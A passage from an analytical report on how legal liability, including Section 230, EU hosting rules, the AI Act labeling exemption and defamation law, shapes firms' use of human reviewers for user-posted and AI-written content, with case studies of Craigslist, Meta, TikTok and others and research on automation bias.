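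A firm can also avoid paying for false statements by barring its model from risky subjects. Suppose 4,000 of the listing site's summaries mention a crime or a lost license, and 400 of those are false. If each false one has a 1% chance of costing $50,000, the site expects to pay $200,000. Reviewers who spend a minute on each of the 4,000 would cost about $1,300 and catch 320 of the false ones, cutting expected payments to $40,000. Telling the model never to mention crimes or licenses would cost almost nothing and leave nothing to pay. The site would therefore choose review only if the 3,600 true warnings were worth more than about $11.50 each to it. They might be worth much more than that to patients, but the site can't easily charge patients for them.

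Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts something similar for search, where cautious AI systems would stop naming businesses whose records are ambiguous. Henderson and colleagues describe another response, which is to train a model to say only positive things about people. This is easier than making the model accurate, but it would hide real misconduct. These are predictions, not observations of what firms have done, but they suggest that own-statement liability may reduce falsehoods without leading firms to employ many people to check for them.

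A disclaimer costs a firm even less. In January 2026 Google told the Chicago court that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters in court, but they have helped Google less so far. Durkin declined to consider them yet because Keene disputes that they appeared, and Adams also postponed the question. The Munich judges found nothing in the Overview itself to warn users that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to verify every link.

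If courts come to accept disclaimers, they could create a new penalty on human review. A warning that "AI may make mistakes" is less convincing on a site that also advertises that its staff check every summary, and a reader who trusts the staff has more reason to believe a false summary. The site could avoid this penalty by reviewing summaries without advertising it, but it would lose any customers the promise might have attracted, and those customers may be the main commercial reason to review.

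### When a user makes the text with AI

Many posts combine a user's work with a machine's. A restaurant owner might ask a chatbot to write a description that falsely accuses a competitor of failing an inspection, then submit it to a listing site, where an employee approves it. If the chatbot came from a company other than the site, the site has only received a user's post. Under *Batzel* and *Jones*, the site should keep its Section 230 protection even though its employee approved the post. In Europe, approval could count as an active role or as adopting the post, just as it could if the owner had written every word.

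The legal position changes if the site provides the writing tool. A data-privacy lawyer told Fortune (2025) that some courts have excused companies whose algorithms process users' input in a "content neutral" way. Fixing the layout of a description would presumably qualify, but adding an accusation the owner never made would not if other courts follow Seeborg's March ruling. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises platforms to keep hosting separate from generating. It thinks Section 230 may protect a platform that uses generative AI to moderate posts but not one that uses it to enhance or revise them.

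The table applies these rulings to the listing site. Most entries are inferences, because no court has decided a case in which an employee approved a user's AI-generated post.

| How the description was made | Section 230 protection without approval | What an employee's approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner used another company's chatbot | Probably yes | Little in the US; in Europe it may cost the site its hosting exemption |
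| The site's tool only changed the layout | Probably yes | The same |
| The site's tool added a false claim | Doubtful | Not the site's status, but it may show what the site knew |
| The site's model wrote it from public records | Probably not | The same as for an added false claim |

The old penalty on approval therefore remains strongest in Europe, for posts that users bring from elsewhere. In the United States, the larger risk comes from a reviewer's changes to the text. If the employee deletes the accusation against the competitor, the site keeps its protection. But if she asks the site's own AI tool to make the description more persuasive and the tool adds a made-up second failed inspection, the site has probably become an author of that claim, which she has approved.

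## What firms have done, and whether liability was the reason

When courts or legislatures have raised the legal risk of hosting users' material, some firms have closed the service or switched off comments. There is much less evidence that legal risk has led firms to keep a service running but remove its human reviewers. The largest recent cuts in human review, at Meta and TikTok, seem to have more to do with better software and pressure to cut costs than with liability.

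### The predictions after Mavrix

The Ninth Circuit's 2017 ruling against LiveJournal, whose moderators approved posts before publication, led several lawyers to predict less human moderation. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that providers might stop screening for infringement or "scale back any manual review". Mass Law Blog's *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017) pointed out that if no moderator sees a watermark, nobody at the site knows about the infringement, so the ruling rewarded sites for posting everything. WILMap expected the ruling to affect Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as well as small forums.

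Facebook and YouTube hired more people instead. Less than a month after the ruling, Facebook said it would add 3,000 reviewers to its 4,500, because users had been broadcasting killings and suicides live. In December 2017, YouTube announced that Google would have more than 10,000 people working to address harmful content in 2018.

*Mavrix* may still have had an effect. Most of these reviewers looked at posts that were already online, whereas the ruling increased the legal risk for sites that approved posts before publishing them. Small sites with queues like LiveJournal's were most at risk, and nobody seems to have counted how many of them dropped the queue. No platform is known to have said that it cut moderators because of the ruling, and no published study appears to have tested the prediction.

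The legal risk of screening also fell within a year, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Ventura Content v. Motherless* (2018) that a site could screen out illegal material and keep its safe harbor. According to an update on Mass Law Blog, the court distinguished this from LiveJournal's practice of choosing posts that would appeal to readers. A site that had not yet reorganized its staff would then have had little legal reason to stop screening for illegal material.

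In 1998, Yahoo feared it would lose the new copyright safe harbor because its employees visited websites to decide which to include in its directory. Disruptive Competition Project's *The Ninth Circuit's Erroneous Discouragement of Moderators in Mavrix v. LiveJournal* recounts that congressional committees responded by praising the directory's "human judgment and editorial discretion". They wrote that courts should not apply the knowledge test in a way that discouraged such work. By the time Yahoo closed the directory in 2014, most people had long since switched to automated search, and a hand-edited directory could not compete.

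### Craigslist leaves the personals business

The Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018 (FOSTA) created an exception to Section 230. Anyone who runs a website to promote or facilitate prostitution can go to prison for up to 10 years, and Fortune (2018) also reported penalties for reckless disregard of sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote, before the president signed the bill. It wrote that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services.

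According to The Next Web (2018), Craigslist closed its personals section for American cities but left it open in other countries. Craigslist was running the same service under two sets of laws, and it withdrew where the law had just changed. The comparison isn't perfect, because its American owners might still have worried about prosecution over the foreign pages. But wages, volume and software can't easily explain why it closed the personals in Chicago and not in Toronto.

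There is therefore strong evidence that liability caused the closure, but Craigslist closed the service rather than keeping it open without reviewers. Earlier, from 2009, the company had people check every advertisement in its adult services section before publication. It closed that section in 2010 under political pressure from state attorneys general, even though a federal court had ruled that Section 230 protected it.

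In a June 2018 presentation, Goldman argued that FOSTA had revived the moderator's dilemma by basing liability on knowledge. He added a third choice, leaving the industry, to the usual two of perfect removal or none. Craigslist closed its personal ads, and Reddit removed several forums at about the same time, according to MediaPost's *Passage Of Sex-Trafficking Law Spurs Craigslist To Shutter Personal Ads*. Neither company is an example of a firm that stopped reviewing user content. Such firms may exist, but they would be unlikely to announce it, because a plaintiff could use the announcement as evidence of willful blindness.

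*More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) summarizes a study by Helen Shuxuan Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael D. Smith. They found that the number of commercial sex advertisements recovered after FOSTA but was spread across more sites, with most of the market moving offshore. If the offshore sites check advertisements less, FOSTA may have reduced checking overall without leading any one firm to dismiss a reviewer. The researchers counted advertisements, not moderators, so their study can't show whether this happened.

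### Closing comments after Voller

Dylan Voller, whose treatment in youth detention had caused a national scandal in Australia, sued several news companies over comments that readers had left on their Facebook pages. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court of Australia held that the companies had published the comments by setting up the pages and encouraging people to respond, whether or not they knew what the comments said. The court did not decide whether the companies had a defense.

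For a publisher exposed to liability from the start, the cost model predicts more checking or fewer comments. Later that month, CNN asked Facebook to help it turn off comments on all its posts in Australia. Facebook refused but said CNN could turn them off post by post. CNN then blocked Australians from its main Facebook pages. Some Australian publishers and politicians closed comments on sensitive posts.

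CNN could have chosen human review. Earlier in the case, an expert witness had explained that a publisher could hide almost all comments by filtering for very common words, then have employees release the acceptable ones. Suppose that CNN's pages received 5,000 comments a day and that 2% of their readers were in Australia (both figures are invented). To keep that 2%, employees would have to review comments from all over the world, which would take about 14 hours a day at ten seconds a comment.

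The Estonian news site Delfi faced similar liability but announced a team of moderators after losing in its country's highest court. Estonia was Delfi's home market, so leaving would have cost it far more than leaving Australia cost CNN. Liability seems to have affected both firms, and neither left its comments open and unread, but the value of the market may explain why CNN withdrew and Delfi hired moderators.

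### Trending and MSN

A small team of contractors used to choose and describe the news stories in Facebook's Trending section. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former contractors that the team had suppressed conservative news. Facebook said it found no evidence of systematic bias, but in August it dismissed the team and let software choose most of the topics. It said this would let Trending cover more topics for more people around the world.

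Within days, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologized, and no lawsuit over the story appears to have followed. Some employees still checked whether topics were real news, so the absence of people can't fully explain the failure.

The timing of Facebook's decision to dismiss its Trending editors suggests that politics mattered most, though Facebook itself cited volume. The change also had a legal advantage, because the short descriptions the editors wrote for stories were Facebook's own words and therefore outside Section 230. Afterward, Trending relied more on other people's text. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision, and Facebook could have gained much the same protection by keeping the editors to choose stories but not describe them.

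In 2020 Microsoft ended the contracts of dozens of journalists who selected and edited stories for its MSN news site, and gave more of their work to software. Soon afterward, MSN illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a picture of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in Little Mix. Both women are of mixed race. Microsoft said the dismissals resulted from an ordinary business review and did not mention legal risk.

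MSN promoted an article from the website BNN Breaking about a broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct. The article used a photograph of the wrong man, the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning. Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN in Ireland. Microsoft had replaced editors with software, but this did not keep it from being sued. An editor in Ireland might have recognized Fanning, but one working quickly through stories for several countries might not have.

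### Meta's shift to AI review

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would give more moderation work to newer AI systems and use fewer outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had paid people at companies such as Accenture to review posts. Meta (2026) gave accuracy and scale as reasons, and said software was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. In early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

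Meta's announcement does not mention liability, but this is only weak evidence that liability was not the reason, since a company might leave out a legal motive. The work Meta left to people is more informative. Meta said people would still play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police. In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's worst legal problem came from employees who had considered contacting the police. A company mainly concerned with keeping its employees from learning about dangerous users would be more likely to automate police reporting first.

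The Financial Times reported in June that Meta could save billions of dollars a year by using language models to review content. A Chinese summary of the report, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the information to four people familiar with the plans. They said that language models had taken over about 50% of requests for human review so far that year, and that human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90%. The summary describes the change as part of a wider plan to cut operating costs while Meta invests heavily in AI.

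Employees told the Guardian that some moderation groups had lost half or two-thirds of their staff by November (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). They said the software removed legitimate posts and handled nuance poorly, especially outside English. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since an average improvement can hide worse results in less common languages. The dispute is about whether the software works well enough to justify the cuts, and neither side has suggested that Meta made them to avoid liability for what reviewers knew.

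Employing reviewers carries legal risks unrelated to intermediary liability. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A company that automates review of violent videos avoids some of these claims and spares people from watching the videos. Such lawsuits can therefore make human review less attractive even under a status-neutral rule.

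Politics has also affected Meta's use of people to check content. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, in which people at outside organizations checked viral claims, but keep the program in other countries. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta was again acting differently in different countries, but American law had not just become harsher on fact-checking. A comparison between countries can isolate the effect of liability only if their politics did not also change in different ways.

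### TikTok's cuts in several countries

TikTok told EU regulators that it had 6,354 moderators covering the region in October 2024. Its report for the first half of 2026 gave a figure of 3,738, according to Social Media Today. That is 41% lower, though 64 more than in late 2025. The EU's protection for voluntary checks, which removes part of the penalty for human moderation, applied throughout this period.

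More cuts followed on July 1, 2026, when TikTok announced plans to eliminate 667 jobs in Ireland, or 40% of its workforce there, mostly in its moderation and safety department. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that 320 new jobs would reduce the overall loss to about 300. TikTok also cut safety jobs in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia that summer, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In August it announced that it would close an office in Nashville and lay off 250 employees, including moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

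These places have different liability rules, so a change in one country's law is unlikely to explain all the cuts. But a moderator's location doesn't determine which country's law applies to a post. The Dublin department, for example, covered the Middle East and Latin America as well as Europe. The cuts are therefore less informative than Craigslist's decision to close its personals in one country and keep them open in others.

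infoLibre (2026), which published a Spanish version of an investigation by the French site Mediapart, reports that TikTok and Meta are also moving some of the work to cheaper countries. That points to cost as the motive. A reviewer in a cheaper country can learn just as much about an illegal video as one in Dublin, so moving the job does little to protect a firm from liability based on knowledge. It does reduce the wage bill.

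TikTok may have had other motives. Some of the moderators it dismissed in London have accused it of trying to stop them from forming a union, which TikTok denies. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), a former moderator, Lynda Ouazar, said the work involved watching pornography, terrorist material, rapes and the sexual exploitation of children. Automation reduces people's exposure to such videos, which is a real benefit whatever TikTok's main reason was.

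The volume of uploads only partly explains why platforms let software remove content without human review. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review. Confirming each of those 98 million automatic removals, at 30 seconds each, would have taken about 900 people working full-time. TikTok reported four times that many moderators. Finding the violations without software would take far more people, because they would have to watch the lawful uploads too. So TikTok has to use software to search for violations, but leaving the final decision to software is a choice about cost and speed.

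### What the European figures count

Online platforms must send the European Commission a record each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. A copy of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* saved in September 2026 showed 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms had labeled 43% of them fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to social networks because online shopping services dominate the total. Maynard warns that Google Shopping alone can account for hundreds of millions of records a month.

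*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared records of about 630 million decisions that eight social networks made in the second half of 2025 with the companies' own transparency reports. Those reports followed a common EU template for the first time. The records and the reports often differed on how much of the work people did.

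| Platform | What its records in the database indicate | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% of decisions fully automated | Its own report gives a broadly similar share, but a much larger number of decisions |
| Facebook and Instagram | No decisions fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automation |
| Pinterest | 99% of decisions partly automated, after people found the material | Its own report describes very high levels of full automation |
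| X | Nearly all decisions made without automation | It made practically all of them on the day the material appeared |

Anyone using the database to test for a liability effect could therefore mistake a change in labeling for a change in staffing. Counts of moderators have problems too. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without explaining what they did, and platforms may count a person who speaks several languages more than once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives no reviewer numbers.

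The database also records only material that platforms restricted. It does not show how many posts employees reviewed and left up, and those decisions matter most here because checking usually creates liability when a reviewer reads an unlawful post and leaves it up. A platform could stop reviewing borderline posts entirely, and the share of automated removals might hardly change.

### How firms check text that AI wrote

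The Associated Press (AP) began using software to write company earnings reports in 2014. At first, people checked every story before it went out. A few months later, once errors had become rare enough, the AP began publishing most of the stories automatically. It went from covering about 300 companies a quarter to about 3,000. The AP was responsible for its stories whether or not an editor had read them, so removing the editors could not have moved it into a legal category with less liability. More likely, the AP stopped checking most stories because the checks no longer caught enough mistakes to justify their cost and because financial news loses value quickly.

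Other publishers kept human review. Beginning in November 2022, the technology site CNET used software to draft 77 articles, mostly about personal finance, and said that an editor had reviewed each one. It corrected 41 of the articles after readers found basic errors. CNET's editors had missed many errors, but the company had not avoided human review to protect itself from liability.

Search companies disclose less about how they check individual answers. After Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza in 2024, the company said it had tested the feature on samples of searches before launch and had since made more than a dozen technical improvements. It did not mention having people approve answers. Too little is public to establish whether Google checks more answers now that courts have begun treating it as the speaker.

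In December 2024, an AI feature that condensed news notifications on Apple's phones falsely attributed to the BBC a report that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the next month. The software ran on users' own phones, so Apple's employees could not check summaries before users saw them. Concern for Apple's reputation is enough to explain the suspension, although its lawyers may also have been worried.

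### Evidence that would isolate liability

The best test would compare a firm's use of reviewers in two countries before and after only one of them changed its law. The Munich ruling on AI Overviews might allow such a comparison. Google offers German-language search in both Germany and Austria, with similar software and users. If it began checking answers about named businesses only in Germany after May 2026, or stopped giving such answers only there, liability would be the most likely reason. But if Google expected Austrian courts to follow the Munich ruling, it might change both services at once, and the comparison would miss the effect of liability.

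The effect of *Mavrix* would be harder to study by comparing American states. Mass Law Blog noted that copyright owners can often sue a website in the Ninth Circuit even if it operates elsewhere, so sites in other states were not a true comparison group. A researcher could instead compare photograph forums with text-only forums that used similar approval queues. Both were at risk from the ruling in principle, but photo agencies sue far more often than the owners of short text posts. If the photograph forums dropped their queues faster after April 2017 and began restoring them after *Motherless*, that would be good evidence for the critics' view. Old copies of forum rules might be enough to test this.

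No published study appears to have used either approach to measure how liability changes the number of human reviewers or the share of material they check. The research on FOSTA comes closest, but it measures advertisements. In *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA*, Goldman complains of "how little we know about FOSTA and its real-world effects", and researchers know even less about the other legal changes.

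Internal documents could fill some of the gap, but those that become public are likely to understate legal motives. Employees can leak a budget, and a company may tell investors how much it expects to save, but legal advice is usually confidential and courts rarely force a company to disclose it. If a lawyer told a company in 2017 to stop approving photographs by hand, the public might see only a smaller moderation team and a statement about efficiency.

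## Laws that require a human, and how well human review works

While Meta and TikTok were replacing reviewers with software, European lawmakers were writing rules that require or reward human involvement. Most of the requirements apply to firms, such as employers and lenders, that use AI to make decisions about people, so they rarely conflict with the liability rules for publishers. A rule that took effect in August 2026 comes much closer to conflicting with them, because it excuses publishers from labeling AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds responsibility for publishing it. Whether the law should favor review also depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch, and experiments give reason to doubt that they catch enough.

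### Where European law requires a person

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

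Most of these duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

A jobs site that uses AI to target job advertisements falls into these categories, but a news site or business-listing site doesn't just by publishing AI-written text. Under Article 26, if the jobs site has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. Because this duty depends on what the site knows, it might prefer to have no human overseers who could discover a risk, but Article 26 requires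 it to have them.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person affected can still demand human intervention. A marketplace that automatically closed a trader's account might have to provide it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore cannot safely avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the score indicates.

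In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The proposal was still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that member states dropped the change from a draft compromise.

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement in content moderation, but only at the appeal stage. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on users' complaints, and the platform can't leave those decisions entirely to software. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording lets staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the largest platforms decided about 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Examining each one for a minute would have taken about 840 people working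 full-time for those six months.

Platforms fully or partly reversed 39% of those decisions, which suggests that a second look changes many results. Users tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the share of mistakes among all removals is probably much lower. The totals also don't show how often a person looked at the complaint. A platform takes some legal risk each time it restores a post, because if the post is unlawful, the reviewer's decision may give the platform the knowledge that makes it lose the hosting exemption. Fear of that loss isn't decisive, since platforms would then reject nearly every appeal.

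### The labeling exemption

Article 50(4) of the AI Act affects publishers most directly. Since August 2, 2026, firms that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it if they used AI to write or alter it. A firm can omit the label if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to PPC Land, fines can reach 3% of turnover.

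The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the rule took effect, define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control requires an editor with the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review, a written policy or a quick approval does not count. If software substantively rewrites the article after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

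Under Article 50(4), a review has to be thorough to help the publisher. Spending only a few seconds on each photograph, as LoopNet's employee did, would not meet that standard, though it helped the company in its American copyright case.

Under the second condition, whoever holds editorial responsibility must have "ultimate legal responsibility over the publication", and readers must be able to find that person's or company's contact details easily. A publisher that wants to omit the label therefore can't claim that nobody answers for an article because software wrote it. National law still decides whether the publisher has defamed anyone, but a claimant would know whom to sue and could quote the publisher's own notice.

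Publishers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). News organizations already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must identify who is responsible and describe their review staff and procedures, but need not document the review of each article.

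In the Commission's examples, the rule covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not ordinary product descriptions or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. Most of the listing site's summaries would probably fall outside the rule. A summary warning that a dentist had lost her license might be covered, because public health and consumer safety count as matters of public interest.

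### A news site with AI-written articles

Suppose a German company publishes local news for towns in Germany and Ohio. Its model turns council minutes into 1,000 articles a month. One Ohio article says that a builder bribed a planning officer, but the minutes record that the builder reported a demand for a bribe. As a private person, the builder has to prove negligence. If the article had accused the council leader instead, she would have to prove actual malice.

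| What the site did | Labeling rule | Claim by the builder | Claim by the council leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published it unread, with a label | Complied | He wins if a reasonable site would have checked | The site probably wins |
| Approved it after a glance, without a label | Broke the rule | He probably wins, because a glance shows little care | The site wins unless the editor had serious doubts |
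| Checked the facts but missed the error in good faith, without a label | Complied, if it named who was responsible | The site can argue that it took reasonable care | The site wins |
| Checked the facts, had serious doubts and published anyway, without a label | Probably complied | He probably wins, and may get punitive damages | She wins if she can prove the doubts |

The two bodies of law agree most in the builder's case. Under both, a site is better off if its editor compared the article with the minutes, and a glance counts for little. Accepting editorial responsibility also adds little legal risk for this site, because its own model wrote the article and a court would probably treat the site as the speaker anyway.

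The labeling rule and American defamation law conflict in the council leader's case. The labeling rule encourages the site to have an employee check the article about her. Defamation law doesn't reward the site for checking, and an editor's recorded doubts could lose it the case, because she needs to prove an employee's state of mind.

A site also has to decide whether to keep records of its reviews before it knows who will sue. The code doesn't require a note on each review, and a site worried about a claim from the council leader may prefer not to keep one. If the builder sued, the same site would want a dated note showing that an editor had compared the article with the minutes.

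The label might also help in court. Warnings about errors helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim, so a site that omits the label may give up part of a defense. That defense would probably be weak, because the label discloses only that AI wrote the text. According to the code, labels are not meant to inform readers about trustworthiness.

For most sites, wages will matter more than any of this. Suppose that five of the 1,000 articles contain unlawful falsehoods about private people, and that each has a 1% chance of costing the site $50,000 if nobody checks it. An editor who earns $40 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each article costs $10,000 a month. If the editor catches four of the five, and evidence of care halves the risk from the fifth, expected payments fall from $2,500 to $250. Review pays for itself only if omitting the label and any other commercial benefits of accuracy are worth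 at least $7.75 an article. A one-minute glance would cost 67 cents per article. The site may be tempted to have the editor glance at each article and still omit the label, and a regulator would have trouble proving this without records of individual reviews.

The conflict is sharper when a site publishes AI text that outsiders submit. The Commission's examples of text that still needs a label include an AI-generated book on climate change that its author sells through an online marketplace. The book needs a label because nobody competent has reviewed it, and the Commission specifically mentions that the marketplace has not. This suggests that a marketplace's review might help an author avoid the label. But a marketplace that checked the book's accuracy and accepted legal responsibility for publishing it could lose the EU hosting exemption. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act might not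 protect the marketplace, because it covers efforts to find illegal material. A cautious marketplace would therefore leave both the review and the legal responsibility to the author.

### What reviewers miss

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people do badly. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the employee who has the final say. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

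*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score predicted defendants' behavior better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. On average, their changes made the algorithm's predictions worse. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that participants who had an automated aid in simulated flying tasks cross-checked their instruments less and followed the aid's bad advice.

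*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a language model that they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". None of the simple aids tested improved their accuracy overall, although showing arguments for both possible answers did help when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants who did their own research online became more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. This is discouraging for news sites, whose editors are supposed to look things up.

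An editor has an advantage over these participants, because an editor can check whether council minutes record a bribe, while nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Comparing each sentence with the minutes is more reliable than general research, as long as the minutes are complete and the editor actually reads them. But CNET's editors could also have checked the facts in the AI-written articles they reviewed, and the company later had to correct more than half of those articles. Because the tasks differ, the experiments don't show what share of errors editors catch, but they are a good reason not to assume that text is accurate because a person approved it.

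Reliable software makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect. If a model makes one serious error in 200 articles, an editor who checks 30 a day will encounter one about every seven working days on average. After approving 199 correct articles, the editor may read the next with less suspicion, even though the site is paying for the review mainly to catch these rare errors.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

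Radiologists now often read scans with the help of AI. A study in *NEJM AI* tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who missed something the AI had found. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented malpractice cases and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in what the AI had found and whether they included its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

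| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, participants judged a radiologist who made the same mistake in every version of the case. They were much more likely to hold the radiologist liable when an AI had been right than when there was no AI. Bernstein thinks people may assume that AI gets everything right.

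A hospital can reduce this effect by changing when radiologists read scans. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleeding. About 75% of participants held the radiologist liable if the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI flagged it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the figure was 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. The extra reading made the radiologist look more careful, though it didn't help the patient in this case.

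Jurors also seem to prefer doctors who agree with the software. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to rate how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was on a seven-point scale. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every case. Among 1,202 American adults, the unusual dose averaged 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor had overruled the AI to give it. The standard dose averaged 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 against its advice. Agreeing with the AI thus raised the average rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. The pattern was less consistent among German adults and doctors.

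These participants read short descriptions, without lawyers, witnesses or discussion with other jurors, and medical negligence differs from defamation. But an editor can be in the same position as the radiologist. Suppose the listing site installs a program that flags summaries that may describe the wrong person. It flags 5,000 of the 100,000 summaries, but only 400 of those summaries are false, so an editor who clears a flagged summary is right 92% of the time. A juror who hears only that the program flagged the dentist's summary and the editor published it anyway may conclude that the editor was reckless. The site should therefore record how often the program flags accurate summaries, since the first study suggests that jurors are more lenient once they know an AI's error rate.

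If jurors punish reviewers for disagreeing with software, reviewers have a personal reason to agree with it. The site could protect itself by letting the program block every flagged summary automatically, but it would lose 4,600 true ones. Or it could keep paying an editor to review the flagged summaries, but it could expect the editor to reject nearly all of them to avoid being punished.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", in an article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew made fatal errors.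 In much of the public discussion, people blamed the pilots, although automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A later case fits her account even better. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for looking away, but Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch attentively for hours while the car did almost all the driving.

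This possibility reverses the usual worry about liability and oversight, because a firm that can shift blame to reviewers may want more of them, even if they can't do much. Shifting liability is harder in defamation, where an employer is normally liable for what its employees publish at work. Individuals face more risk where a law makes a named person responsible. Article 50(4) allows that person to be an employee, but a company can name itself instead. Naming the company seems fairer if the editor doesn't control how many articles arrive each day.

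### What weak review argues for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. They list nine roles a person may fill: correcting errors, keeping the system working in an emergency, explaining decisions, treating those affected with dignity, being accountable for the result, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving human jobs, and helping people use the system. A person who fills one role well can be useless in another.

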